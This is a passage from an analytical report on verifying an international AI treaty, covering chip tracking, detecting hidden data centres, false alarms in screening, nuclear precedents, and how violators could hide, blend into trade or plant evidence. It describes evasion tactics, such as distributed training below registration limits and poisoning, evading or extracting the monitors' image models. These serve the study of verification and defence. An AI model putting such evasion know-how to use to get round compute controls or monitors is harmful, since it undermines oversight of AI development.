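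Wasil and colleagues recommend combining the methods so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. They concede that a state could still disguise a site or spread its computing over several smaller ones.

### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that monitors should concentrate on chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Their report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. They expect secret sites to be hard to detect and developers to get better at training one model across many sites. Chips are also closer than buildings to what a treaty would regulate. A state can build a data hall almost anywhere, but very few factories can make the chips.

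The method starts by counting chips. States declare the chips they have, and inspectors visit the data centres to check the numbers and use cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. Inspectors also watch the factories, so that every new chip is registered before it reaches a buyer. Future chips might report their own locations by measuring how quickly they can exchange signals with several servers around the world. If chips go missing, the monitors know how much computing power to look for, even if they don't know where it is.

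Registering chips avoids having to search a whole country, but it needs far more cooperation. Public trade records cannot replace an inspector in a chip factory, especially in a country that makes its own chips. The register would also start with gaps. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, and court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The shipments that C4ADS traced through trade records probably contained a few hundred chips. An honest Chinese declaration could fill many of the gaps, but monitors would have no complete sales record to check it against.

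Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but relying more on the chips. The case for monitoring data centres is strongest in the first years of an agreement, when many chips would have incomplete histories. Searching for data centres also provides an independent check on the chip register, because finding a large undeclared one would show that its chips had not been counted.

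### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place constantly exchange results over very fast cables. In *distributed training*, each site trains on its own share of the data and exchanges the resulting changes to the model with the other sites over slower links. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, as many as the large site in the table. Each would use about 7.5 MW, and none would have to look like a very large data centre.

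*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by another MIRI researcher, examines a more extreme version. It starts from MIRI's draft agreement, which requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft treats separate machines as one cluster if they work on the same task or if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. An evader could still set up thousands of small *nodes*, each below the limit, and link them over ordinary internet connections. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one node would see a small, lawful-looking group of chips, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

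The researcher built a simulation to estimate how well such a network would train a model. Based on the results, MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and under the old rule an evader could have put more of them in each node. According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model this way and requires five times as many nodes.

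Satellites would be almost useless against such a network, because a node of 16 H100s uses only about 24 kilowatts (1.5 kilowatts a chip), roughly as much as eight electric kettles. MIRI relies on other ways to detect it. The first count of chips should leave few to hide. Inspectors who visit a suspicious node may find traffic that leads to the others, even if the evader has disguised some of it. Most importantly, a network of tens of thousands of nodes needs technicians to install and maintain every one, and the agreement would protect and reward those who report it. MIRI therefore thinks the operation is highly unlikely to stay secret.

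The argument from numbers is persuasive for a private company that has to rent thousands of rooms. It is weaker for a government, which could put the nodes in barracks, universities and telephone exchanges and tell the technicians they were maintaining an ordinary network. The simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. A state confident that inspectors will not come could instead use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, which would be harder to explain if found but would involve far fewer people.

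Public data would help a little in finding undeclared computing capacity, whether it was split among twenty medium-sized sites or tens of thousands of tiny nodes. The medium-sized sites would need transformers, cooling and fast connections, and a common contractor or a run of similar orders might link them. The tiny nodes would involve more purchases and witnesses, but each trace would look like normal business.

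### How much could a state hide?

The most detailed attempt to quantify a secret project comes from supporters of an agreement to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Under the proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that each side can inspect.

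Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power out of the deal if it began diverting chips a year in advance. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side competently, and it counts only what China could take without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. Diversion on this scale could therefore still leave suspicious but inconclusive signs.

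Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the reasoning to a general audience. He contributed some of the plan's text, so he is not an independent judge. He writes that most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station can produce, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. By his account, these methods together would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly write that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare.

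The supplement's range is a share of the *world's* computing power, but Alexander applies it to *China's* chips, concluding that at least 98.5 per cent of them would be open to inspection. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, 1.4 per cent of the world's total would be 14 per cent of China's.

In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25 per cent of the world total of about 200 million. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 750 MW, as much as a hundred 7.5 MW sites. More efficient chips would need less power, but the project would still be a large industrial operation.

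The planners nevertheless think a hidden project would be too small to matter for many years. They treat computing power as the main driver of progress, so a project with 0.25 per cent of it would fall further and further behind the open ones. Alexander reports their estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They also think someone would very likely discover a project of that size in that time, though they are less sure of this without new tools such as reliable lie detectors.

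All of this comes from a model, and no one has tested it by trying to hide half a million chips from a monitoring system. The team says its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain about the analysis. One sensitive assumption is about algorithms, because the secret project could do more with the same chips if better methods leaked to it. The plan is meant to limit this by having the open projects advance mainly through more computing power.

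The conclusion also depends on what the hidden chips are for. A project too small to win a race to superintelligence could still break a narrower rule. At the rate in the earlier example, 500,000 H100s would pass the declaration threshold in under six days, and drone software needs far less compute. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may find the covert-project estimates reassuring, but one that wants to limit ordinary military AI has little reason to.

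The estimates assume joint control of chip production, company sales records and inspections, rather than open data, and would look much worse without them. They therefore support Scher and Thiergart's view that chip tracking should be the main method, with satellite images and public records used to look for what it missed.

### What the data centre is for

A monitor who finds an undeclared data centre still won't know whether its use is military, because the building looks the same either way and can do both kinds of work in the same week. Ownership is also a poor guide, because armed forces can buy models that others have trained. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. It reports that the military buys models trained on American computing power,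 and others *distilled* from larger American models, meaning trained to imitate their answers. An army that buys such a model needs no large data centre of its own. The developer may have trained the model in a declared commercial data centre in another country, before anyone had a military customer in mind.

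## Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 10,000 firms in a state buy motors, cameras and small AI computers, and that five of them supply a secret drone plant. Software screens them all with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five violators and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent firms. About 4 per cent of the roughly 104 flagged firms are violators.

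That 4 per cent is the system's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real violations. It is low because the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are violations, is only 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent. Innocent firms outnumber violators by about 2,000 to one, so mistakenly flagging a small share of them produces far more alarms than correctly flagging most of the violators.

### Bayes' rule

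The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen the evidence. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator, *bd*, is the share of all firms that are violators and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and get flagged. In the example, the fraction of flagged firms that are violators is 0.00045 ÷ (0.00045 + 0.009995), or 4.3 per cent.

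Better detection hardly changes the result. If the software caught all five violators, precision would rise only to 4.8 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent firms flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.045% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% |

For an even chance that a flagged firm is guilty, the software can wrongly flag only about one innocent firm in 2,200.

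The five violators are an assumption. If a state kept its promises and had none, its firms would still produce about 100 flags, all false. Analysts couldn't distinguish this state from one with five violators by counting flags, because the number of false alarms would vary by about ten either way by chance, and the violators would add only four or five flags.

Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem for longer than arms control specialists have. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson described the *base-rate fallacy* in intrusion detection, where people see a low false-alarm rate and forget how rare real attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and that only a few reached 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing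 and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They later attributed this to the base rate.

Test results can hide the problem. If engineers test the software in the example on 500 violators and 500 innocent firms, it will flag 450 violators and five innocent firms, a precision of 99 per cent. In use, the same software has a precision of 4 per cent. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) cautions against test data in which the rare cases are too common and recommends discussing false alarms in relation to the base rate, so that readers can see how much work the alarms would cause.

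### When two sources make the same mistake

One remedy is to pursue only the firms that two different tests both flag. Suppose the first test uses trade records and the second, equally good, uses job adverts. If the tests make their mistakes independently, about 4 violators and 1 innocent firm remain, and precision rises to 80 per cent. However, the detection rate falls from 90 per cent to 81.

Independence here means that an innocent firm flagged for its purchases is no more likely than any other innocent firm to be flagged for its job adverts. That seems unlikely in dual-use trade. A maker of crop sprayers that wins a big order will import thousands of motors and advertise for engineers in the same month. If half of the 100 false alarms are flagged by both tests for reasons like this, about 50 innocent firms remain alongside the 4 violators, and precision is about 7.5 per cent.

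Before any test, the odds that a given firm is a violator are about 1 to 2,000. A violator is 90 times as likely as an innocent firm to fail the first test (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so failing it multiplies the odds by 90. Failing an independent second test multiplies them by 90 again. But if half of the innocent firms that failed the first test also fail the second, failing the second multiplies the odds by only 1.8 (90 per cent against 50 per cent).

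This should affect which data a monitoring agency buys. A customs record and a port record of the same shipment are almost one source, even if the databases look different. A company register that shows two buyers sharing a director is more useful, because honest firms don't share directors just because they have many orders.

The same problem arises with hundreds of weak signs instead of two strong ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that checks people for 1,000 suspicious signs and flags anyone with at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing each sign, and so shows five on average. The chance of showing 15 signs chosen in advance is tiny, but any 15 are enough, so the system flags about 226 innocent people in a million.

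That would mean only two false alarms among the 10,000 firms, provided all 1,000 signs are independent. Suppose instead that the signs come in 200 groups of five, and those in each group always appear together because they reflect the same business activity. An innocent firm then needs to match only three groups to reach 15. The probability of this is about 8 per cent, so the system flags some 800 innocent firms. Doubling the number of independent signs to 2,000 while leaving the threshold at 15 has much the same effect.

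Pollanen concludes that such systems inevitably fail beyond a certain scale, but he calls a system unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. That standard is stricter than treaty monitors need, because they could tolerate some false alarms. His analysis also doesn't cover how many real targets a system would catch, which a monitor would need to know before choosing a threshold.

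### Reading the trade study's counts

The random forest in the NTI and C4ADS trade study seems to have avoided the base-rate problem. It flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments, and analysts rejected only two of the 46. If it missed no shipments that it should have flagged, its false-alarm rate was about 0.03 per cent, below the 0.045 per cent needed in the example.

But the analysts were checking whether each shipment belonged to a company already on a government list, not whether it broke a rule. At least 44 shipments belonged to listed companies, a base rate of 0.7 per cent, which is 14 times the rate in the example. A listed company can import ordinary goods such as office chairs, and bomb parts can go to a company that isn't on the list. So the 96 per cent precision applies only to recognising known companies, and the precision at recognising violations is unknown.

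The six later US listings also do not give a precision for the Pakistani network. They amount to 0.2 per cent of its 3,080 companies, but analysts had not accused all 3,080, and NTI describes the six as companies that C4ADS had picked out as particularly high risk. As with the autoencoder's leads, nobody knows the truth about the rest, and since a listing is not proof, the six do not even set a minimum for the precision.

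The listings don't establish the detection rate either, because calculating it requires knowing how many companies were secretly buying for the nuclear programme. Finding six would mean a detection rate of 75% if there were eight such companies, but only 2% if there were 300. NTI itself cautions that government lists may not be a representative sample of a country's illicit buyers.

### No confirmed violations to learn from

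The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate, because almost every firm is innocent. If the software flags 104 firms out of 10,000, the rate can't be much above 1 per cent, even if all 104 are innocent. Investigating a random sample of those 104 would refine the estimate.

Investigators can measure the detection rate only by testing the software on known violators, and for a military AI treaty there are none yet. They would need many to measure it well. If they knew of five and the software flagged all five, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The software would have to flag 29 out of 29 for them to be confident that the rate was at least 90 per cent.

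Machine learning had a better starting point in nuclear test monitoring. Lueck describes four research groups that presented machine-learning prototypes in 2009 for the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear explosions. The groups had ten years of data with known classifications to train on. Their prototypes made the analysts' work easier and the automatic results more accurate, but the researchers did not consider them ready for use. In 2019, Lueck reported that analysts still had to laboriously correct the network's automatic results by hand.

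Once a treaty existed, the first confirmed cases would be a biased sample, because they would include only the violators who were caught. Suppose half of all violators import their parts and the other half buy at home, leaving no customs records. Software that reads customs data flags 90 per cent of the importers and none of the rest, so its true detection rate is 45 per cent. If investigators have caught only importers, a test on known cases will show a detection rate of 90 per cent. Training the software on those cases would reinforce the bias, as in Lueck's example of police who find crime where the software sends them.

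Old cases also go out of date as chips, suppliers and smuggling routes change. A monitoring agency could create its own test cases by having a team set up trading companies and place suspicious orders. That would measure how often the system detects the tricks the team thought of, but a real violator may use others.

Estimates for hidden data centres have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares detection methods by the size of site they could find. It concludes that a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out with full confidence. Production figures set only a loose limit, because about a million chips might remain untraced to any owner. How well the methods would work together depends largely on intelligence agencies and is hard to estimate from public information, according to the paper.

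### What nuclear monitoring caught and missed

The closest thing to a real detection record comes from nuclear arms control, which Baker (2023) reviewed in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

| Monitoring | Known cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), aimed at declared sites | Seven states that sought nuclear weapons while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Missed secret work in Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia and South Korea; found that North Korea had understated its plutonium production |
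| Safeguards with wider inspection rights, under an Additional Protocol | Iran | Found undeclared nuclear activity, though not its details |
| US–Russian missile treaties with extensive inspections | One alleged serious secret violation, a Russian missile | The United States made the accusation about five years after development began |
| Test-ban sensor network | Six North Korean tests | Detected all six |

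Baker correctly concludes that the strongest system of each kind has no known major failure, but these systems have had very few chances to fail. He calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Even six detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61 per cent, by the same standard as before. The North Korean tests were also an easy case, because underground nuclear explosions shake the ground and the government announced each test. North Korea had not signed the test ban, so the tests were not attempts to cheat on it.

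The misses at undeclared sites matter more for an AI treaty. In six of the seven cases, something other than ordinary safeguards exposed or ended the programme.

The IAEA has investigated undeclared sites in four states, and its own routine work started none of those investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on intelligence tips, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Public data helped later, when commercial satellite images contradicted Iran's claim that nothing had happened at a suspect location during a certain period.

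Some violations may also have gone undiscovered. Baker doubts that there are many, because a state that builds a nuclear bomb usually wants others to know, and new governments sometimes reveal what old ones hid. This argument is weaker for military AI, because a state gains nothing from announcing that its drones can choose their own targets if the treaty forbids such drones and the software works just as well in secret.

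### Leads for human reviewers

Supporters of screening can accept these figures and still argue that 4 per cent is good enough, because the software only has to decide which firms analysts investigate first. Analysts who investigate 50 flagged firms should find about two violators, whereas picking 50 of the 10,000 firms at random would turn up, on average, one violator in every 40 attempts. Baker describes the same approach in nuclear monitoring, where cheap methods with many false alarms are used to identify suspects and expensive, reliable ones are used to examine them.

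Whether this works depends on how long each review takes. Analysts in the trade study checked 46 shipments in about an hour, or 80 seconds each. At that speed, the 104 firms would take a little over two hours. But those analysts only had to match names and addresses. Finding out who owns a firm, what it sells and where its deliveries go might take a day. At eight hours a firm, the list would take more than 800 hours, or roughly a month's work for five analysts, which any government that cared about the treaty could spare.

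The work of reviewing false alarms grows with the number of firms. With a million firms and the same five violators, the software would flag about 10,000 innocent firms, and reviewing them would take 80,000 hours, or about 45 analysts working for a year. A large state could pay for that, but a small treaty body probably could not, especially if new data produced new alarms every month. Analysts could instead rank the firms by score and work down the list until they ran out of time, but they would miss any violator that looked ordinary.

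Authorities in the European Union screen air passengers on a large scale by comparing their records with police databases and preset criteria, then reviewing the matches. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that even 99.9 per cent accuracy would produce 500,000 false alarms a year. In 2019, automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers, and the screening units passed 0.11 per cent of all passengers on to other authorities, according to European Commission figures in a letter from the EDPB, the EU's data protection board. About four in five flags therefore went no further.

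These low percentages show only that the system flagged few people, and some or most of the 0.11 per cent may have been innocent. The Commission nevertheless took them to mean that the system was well targeted. As Wernick and colleagues point out, the EU's highest court requires a person to check every automated match but never defined what counts as a correct match. Treaty monitors would need such a definition to judge how well their reviewers were doing.

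Reviewers make mistakes too. If they keep 90 per cent of the violators and clear 90 per cent of the innocent firms, the list of 104 shrinks to 4 violators and 10 innocent firms, a precision of 29 per cent. A list of 14 is short enough to follow up with diplomatic questions or a few inspections. But reviewers who see only the same purchases and adverts as the software may be unable to clear the maker of crop sprayers, in which case the list would barely shrink. They may also stop paying attention, since a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 96 per cent of the time.

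### Deterrence and the time left to act

A second reply is that monitoring can deter cheating without catching everyone. If a state would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *L* by being caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of being caught exceeds *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). That threshold is 25 per cent when the loss is three times the gain, and 75 per cent when the loss is a third of the gain. The reply is therefore much stronger for a breach that brings a small advantage than for one that might decide a war.

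A programme with many parts also gives monitors several chances to detect it. If the secret plant buys through six trading companies, and analysts have an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing each, they have an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one. But this calculation, too, assumes independence. If one careful manager runs all six companies in the same way, analysts may find either all of them or none, and the chance of exposing at least one stays near 30 per cent.

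Nuclear safeguards offer some evidence that detection deters. At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a state's diversion of the most sensitive material, and in about fifty years no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under full safeguards. Several states instead built secret facilities, where inspection was weak, so good monitoring of declared sites may only have moved the cheating elsewhere. Baker adds that weak monitoring can also encourage cheating, because states that expect others to cheat undetected have a reason to cheat first.

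Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA inspects declared material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. The United States took five years to make its accusation about the Russian missile, but the weapons programme was slow enough to allow for that delay. The missile's tests continued for another two years, and five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100.

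Suppose public data give monitors a 5 per cent chance each month of recognising a secret programme. A drone plant needs 24 months to fill its depots, and other states need six months to respond, so the warning must come by month 18. The chance of a warning by then is 1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or 60 per cent. If trade records arrive three months late, the chance falls to 54 per cent. For an undeclared training run that takes 29 days in an existing data centre, the chance is about 5 per cent, and the model would be finished before anyone could respond.

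## How a violator could hide or mislead

The probabilities so far assume that a violator behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But the state in the opening example would know about the monitoring, and it could respond in three ways:

- *Withholding* means keeping records from monitors, for example by closing a database. It lowers the detection rate.
- *Blending* means making prohibited work look like lawful activity. It also lowers the detection rate, and monitors who lower their threshold to compensate will flag more innocent firms.
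- *Planting* means creating false records or objects. It adds false alarms, and it can use up the time that reviewers needed for the real violator.

### Closing the records

In the trade study, NTI and C4ADS warned that governments might withhold trade data. They expected states to keep collecting accurate data for their own planning, but possibly to restrict access to it, publish it in formats that are hard to collect in bulk, or leave out details. Such withholding does little to hinder a state's own planning, because only outsiders lose the information.

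Governments and courts have cut off access to several kinds of records, mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. In late 2021, foreign ship-tracking companies lost most of the signals they had received from stations on the Chinese coast, around the time a new Chinese data protection law took effect. Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022, the European Union's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that had opened registers of companies' real owners to the public. The Chinese military's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which CSET studied, are no longer online.

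When a country withholds data, how much monitors lose depends on who else has the same information. Russia's trading partners still record what they sell to it, and satellites can pick up ships' signals, though less reliably near crowded ports. But often nobody outside a country has a copy of its ownership register.

Commercial satellite images seemed harder for the photographed state to withhold because it does not own the satellites, but during the war with Iran in 2026 pressure came from the satellite owner's own government. On 9 March the Californian company Planet Labs told customers that it would delay new images of Iran, the Persian Gulf and allied bases by 14 days, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). Its competitor Vantor limited who could order or buy images of some areas, and said that no government had required this. On 5 April Planet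 announced that it would withhold the images indefinitely, according to Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*. Planet said the US government had asked all suppliers of satellite images to do the same, according to Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, which relays Reuters.

Planet restored its Middle East images by early July, SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November, Washington was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which describes New York Times reporting.

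Europe's free satellite images were affected too. The investigative group Bellingcat compared when the satellites took pictures with when the pictures became available. It found that pictures of Gaza, Israel and nearby areas had been delayed by about an extra 24 hours since 28 March. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it was restricting some images but did not say where.

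A delay of a day or two weeks in getting satellite images hardly matters to a treaty monitor, because a data centre takes 18 to 30 months to build. Withholding the images indefinitely would matter a great deal, unless another supplier had them. There are many possible suppliers: the OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026) cites a count of 472 earth observation satellites in 2024, of which private operators ran 270. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that newsrooms that lost access to Planet's images turned to blurrier European ones. It also quotes the researcher Ollie Ballinger, who says that American suppliers are sensitive to pressure because Washington is their main customer, and that Iran can get images from Chinese satellites anyway.

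Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government could still photograph the other's territory with its own satellites if companies withheld images. Private researchers and smaller states would lose more because they depend on whichever companies will sell to them, and an American company may be least willing to sell images of a site that the US government wants to hide.

### Blending into ordinary trade

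A classifier learns which traits set past violators apart from honest firms. Suppose the front companies in its training data were mostly new, shared directors, and suddenly placed large orders. None of these traits is necessary for building drones, so a violator that knows the criteria can use older companies with separate directors and spread out its orders. The classifier would still flag honest firms that happen to fit the pattern.

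In the example of 10,000 firms and five violators, this might cut the detection rate from 90 to 20 per cent and leave the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent. The software would then flag one violator and about 100 innocent firms, so its precision would fall from 4 to 1 per cent. The software's engineers might not notice, because a test on the old cases would still give a detection rate of 90 per cent.

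A violator can learn the software's criteria without stealing it, by reading published studies, subscribing to the same databases, or comparing the companies that a government has sanctioned with those it has left alone. NTI observes that illicit nuclear buyers change their routes and suppliers after law enforcement acts against them. Each successful case therefore makes the next one somewhat harder to find by the same method.

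Traces that come from what a project needs are harder to remove than those that come from its managers' habits. A drone plant needs the same number of motors whether it buys them through six companies or sixty. Software that adds up a whole country's motor purchases is therefore harder to evade than software that scores each company separately, but it can reveal only a large breach.

Monitors can also keep their criteria secret, although this makes it harder to share evidence with other governments. Retraining the software helps only once investigators have caught some of the violators who adapted.

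Random checks avoid the problem because a violator cannot lower its chance of being chosen by changing its habits. If analysts choose 100 of the 10,000 firms at random each month, they have only a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of the five violators. Over 18 months, with a fresh draw each time, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Analysts would still have to recognise the violator when they looked at it, and at eight hours a firm the checks would take 800 hours a month. Any violators found this way would also give engineers a fairer test of whether the software still works.

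### Planting false evidence

Armies have long used decoys, and some now design them to fool AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side appeared to destroy the other's artillery. The defenders had set out dummy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The attackers, relying on sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired at the dummies and gave away their own positions. By the end of the exercise, the attackers had lost more than half of their firing units.

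Chinese companies sell decoys, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Brady Africk, who writes on defence, reported that Russia had added decoys to air bases near Ukraine to mask activity there or attract Ukrainian drones.

Another reason for a treaty violator to plant evidence is to overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose analysts can review about 104 firms a month, the length of the list in the earlier example. If the violator adds 1,000 false leads that look equally suspicious, analysts will have only a 9 per cent chance of reaching any particular firm that month. The software would still flag 90 per cent of violators, but analysts would review only about 8 per cent of all violators. Reviewing the highest-scoring firms first would not help if the violator had designed the false leads to score highly.

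A state could also frame an innocent rival by forging job adverts for a weapons plant, posting photographs of its supposed interior and registering a company with a suggestive name. Analysts who checked these sources against each other would find that they agreed, because the same forger had made them all. A violator might instead plant leads to a harmless workshop on its own territory, wait for an accusation and invite journalists inside. After two or three such false accusations, other governments would be slower to believe a true report.

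Generative AI has made false evidence easier to produce. A language model can write a hundred job adverts in different styles within minutes, and an image generator can illustrate them. The OECD warns that fake, misread or deliberately misrepresented satellite images can erode trust in real ones, and it cites several deepfake satellite images used in 2025 to exaggerate the effects of military strikes. A genuine image with the wrong date can mislead just as well.

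If a fake satellite image circulates online, monitors can check it by ordering their own image of the same place. Tampering with the images they receive from satellites would be harder to notice. According to the OECD, several earth observation satellites send signals that are unauthenticated or that outsiders can decrypt, so an attacker could substitute false images. The OECD describes this as a weakness and does not report that anyone has exploited it.

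Some sources are easier to flood with false data than others. A false customs record usually needs a registered company and a real crate, or a dishonest official. Anyone can post a false job advert, so monitors should expect most planted leads in sources that are open to anyone.

### Attacks on software that reads satellite images

An attacker can also aim at the model instead of its human users. In *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences describes arms control monitoring as a game between hiders and seekers. She identifies four ways to attack the seekers' AI:

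- *Data poisoning* corrupts the examples on which engineers train a model. If someone slipped in pictures of weapons plants labelled as warehouses, the model might learn to ignore the plants.
- *Model evasion* alters what a trained model sees. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or it may be a painted pattern on a real object.
- *Data inference* reveals what was in the training data. A violator could learn which sites the monitors already know about.
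- *Model extraction* makes a working copy of a model by sending it many inputs and recording its answers. A violator could then test its camouflage on the copy in private.

The last two attacks do not mislead anyone directly, but they make the others easier. Both depend on access to the model. Researchers with full access to a model have recovered the locations of its training images, but an outsider who never sees the model's answers has little information to use. A monitoring agency would therefore be more exposed if it sold its software as a public service than if it kept it in-house.

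Most of the attack studies Jingjie He cites are experiments. She writes that camouflage could "theoretically" create decoys and overwhelm a system with false alarms, and that its security implications for satellite imaging still need thorough study. IQT, a non-profit investor in technology for American intelligence agencies, tested patterned patches meant to fool object detectors in overhead images. Its preliminary work found that the patches may fool a detector but are easy to find, so a patch that hides a lorry from one model could help another model find it.

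Violators have already used the simpler methods in other settings. States have withheld data, illicit nuclear buyers have hidden behind front companies, armies have used physical decoys, and people have circulated fake satellite pictures. Jingjie He also cites two 2023 reports on electromagnetic interference over Crimea and Russia's defences around Sevastopol. None of these cases involved a monitor checking a limit on military AI. Poisoning, inference and extraction attacks, and invisible changes to images, have been shown mainly in laboratories, though a successful poisoning attack might stay secret for years.

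Her defences are mostly good security practice, such as controlling who can change the data and models, making the models more robust, watching for faults, sharing knowledge of threats between organisations, and adapting as risks change. An earlier conference abstract, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), also includes contingency plans. For a treaty body, the obvious contingency plan is to keep enough human analysts to check important sites without the software.

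### What concealment costs

Some kinds of evidence are hard to falsify convincingly. An international shipment may leave records with two customs services, a carrier, an insurer and a bank, so a violator who falsifies one record risks detection if analysts compare it with the others. If each of the four untouched records gives analysts an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing the mismatch, their overall chance is 59 per cent. NTI recommends such comparisons, for instance checking trade data against satellite images or ships' positions, which may be harder to manipulate. This works less well when the violator controls all the parties, as it might for a domestic purchase.

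Large structures are expensive to hide or imitate. In *Satellite warriors*, published by the optics society SPIE, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis explains that analysts almost never see a nuclear weapon or missile. They study infrastructure instead, and when a factory grows, they infer that it may be making more of something.

Using several kinds of sensor makes it even more expensive to hide or fake a site. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* notes that radar satellites can find ships that have switched off their tracking signals, and that effective concealment now has to defeat radar and cameras at the same time. A decoy data centre would need heat as well as a convincing roof. Running 15 MW of heaters for a year, to imitate a site with 10,000 chips, would use about 131 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $10 million at 8 cents each. A rich state could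 pay that for one decoy, but would be unlikely to do so for a hundred. None of this helps much with detecting a drone workshop in an old building, where an ordinary roof is enough to hide the work.

Concealment also slows a programme down, which gives monitors more chances to recognise it. Moving goods through more companies, vetting every worker and splitting a training run across sites all take time. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of recognition each month until month 18 gave monitors a 60 per cent chance of a timely warning. If concealment halves the monthly chance without delaying the programme, the chance of a timely warning falls to 37 per cent. If it also delays the programme by a year, monitors have until month 30 and their chance is 53 per cent, only slightly lower than without concealment. But a team adapting software may only need to tell a few people not to talk,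 which would cause little delay.

These costs will change as both sides improve their methods. RAND compares the contest over military AI with the one between radar and radar countermeasures in the Second World War. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a similar race between states that want to hide a nuclear programme and those trying to find it. Their index is simply:

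*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

*P* is the ability to evade detection at time *t*, and *D* is the ability to detect. The assumed starting values are 20 for *P* and 50 for *D*, so the index, *P* − *D*, starts at −30, in the monitors' favour. *P* then grows smoothly, because commercial demand drives the technology behind it, while *D* jumps when governments react to a crisis. For example, if *P* rises by 7 points a year and *D* rises only once, by 10 points after five years, violators move ahead after about four years and three months, fall behind when the monitors upgrade, and move ahead again less than nine months later.

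The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the problem rather than predict it. Their point about pace still seems sound. A treaty body that needs years to approve new software may face violators who can buy a better model every few months.

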